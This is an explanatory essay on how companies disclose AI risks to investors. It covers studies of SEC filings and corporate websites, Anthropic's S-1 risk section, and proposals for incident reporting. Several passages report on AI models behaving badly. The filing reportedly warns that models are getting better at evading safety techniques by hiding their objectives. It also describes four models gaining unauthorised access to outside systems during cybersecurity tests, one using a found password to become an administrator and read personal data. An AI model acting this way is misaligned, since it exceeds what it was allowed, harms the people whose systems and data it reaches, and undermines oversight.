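Companies also seem to have disclosed AI risks more in response to the general mood than to their own incidents. The researchers found 972 cases of a company disclosing a particular AI risk for the first time, and 94% of them came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year. Similarly, companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but that link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially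 exposed to it.

One vague sentence could be enough to count as a matching risk type. The researchers matched false answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, to a warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Two AI models rechecked 94 matches, and each judged that the passage described the harm in 89 of them, but the main model classed 43 of those passages as only general statements. A stricter test would have raised the undisclosed share above half.

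Under a looser test, which gives a company credit for disclosing any risk in the same broad category, the undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42% overall and from 98% to 58% for harms to society. The researchers object that a warning about inaccurate chatbots would then count as a warning about damage to the news media. That is reasonable, but the 98% still depends partly on how finely they divided the categories. Under either test, companies disclose harms to society less often than other harms.

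The databases rely on press coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist reported. The study also leaves out private companies, which do not file with the SEC, although one of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A company that left out a risk type did not necessarily break the law, since it may have judged correctly that investors would not care.

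The law may even favour leaving a risk out of a report. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by describing the misuse of user data as a possibility after it had already happened. If a company's annual report omits a risk, the SEC can still act, but investors generally cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule unless the omission makes something else in the report misleading.

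### What the largest companies acknowledge

A company can discuss any risk on its website, whether or not it would matter to a reasonable investor. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied websites as well as annual reports from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to find statements about the same 24 risk types in 539 documents, and people checked every result.

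Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. None of the 100 mentioned that AI might concentrate power, or that competition might push developers to release unsafe systems.

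In a separate survey, 272 experts had judged both of those risks to be among the five most likely to cause severe harm by 2030. Across all the risks, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk was not clearly related to how severe the experts thought it was. Companies in the sectors most vulnerable to a risk were more likely to mention it, which again suggests that they pay more attention to what could hurt them. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

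These findings weaken the idea that the SEC's test alone explains the gap, because many of these companies are not American and the documents were not written only for investors. But the expert ratings are forecasts of harms that have mostly not happened, and a food manufacturer has little reason to write about a race between AI laboratories. Acknowledging a risk is also weak evidence that a company protects against it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce.

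### Anthropic's filing

Both studies left out Anthropic because it was not a listed company. It filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

Anthropic's list includes several harms that hardly any large company had acknowledged. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages in which the company tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries. In these passages, Anthropic also warns of cyberattacks and misuse in biology, and says that its models could act harmfully without human intervention and have become better at evading some safety techniques, including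 by hiding their objectives. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) adds chemical weapons, misinformation and repression by authoritarian governments.

Anthropic also reported incidents, which companies in the first study almost never did. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

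Even so, the passages Ortutay quotes often move from the harm to its effect on the company. Anthropic says its models might improve too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation and "could adversely affect our business." The passages describe an accident at another developer as a cause of public backlash and sweeping regulation. They treat even the scale of a catastrophe partly as an insurance problem, since the whole industry might be unable to cover one.

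Commentators differ in how frank they find Anthropic's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and wants a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. These judgements are compatible, because a document can be extreme by Wall Street's standards and still be milder than what Anthropic's staff say elsewhere.

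The law gives Anthropic a strong reason to list every risk. A company that sells new shares can be liable for leaving out a risk it had to disclose, even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. The warnings therefore protect Anthropic from lawsuits by future shareholders, whether or not it reduces any of the dangers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. That duty comes close to double materiality, but it governs directors' decisions and does not require a separate account of the harm.

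Investors may be a poor audience for warnings about the worst risks. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). He is right from an investor's point of view, because a warning of catastrophe does not help anyone choose between Anthropic's shares and a rival's if they would lose just as much with either.

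### Records and warnings

Reporting to investors can make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hans Christensen and three other researchers, who found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a similar result for the climate, in which listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after Britain made them publish the figures in their annual reports.

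In both cases companies had to publish a record of what they had done, and they could not omit it on the grounds that investors would not care. A mine owner can improve a published injury record only by reducing injuries or undercounting them. Most AI risk factors are warnings about what might happen, which a company can repeat each year whatever its products do.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the changes that did follow AI incidents to regulators, courts or the press rather than to anything in a securities filing. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

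Some researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to tell investors about important events between regular reports. A rule limited to incidents that investors would consider important would miss many of the 950 incidents that companies never disclosed by type. A rule modelled on the mining rule would list the kinds of injury or loss that a company must count, including those too small to affect its share price.
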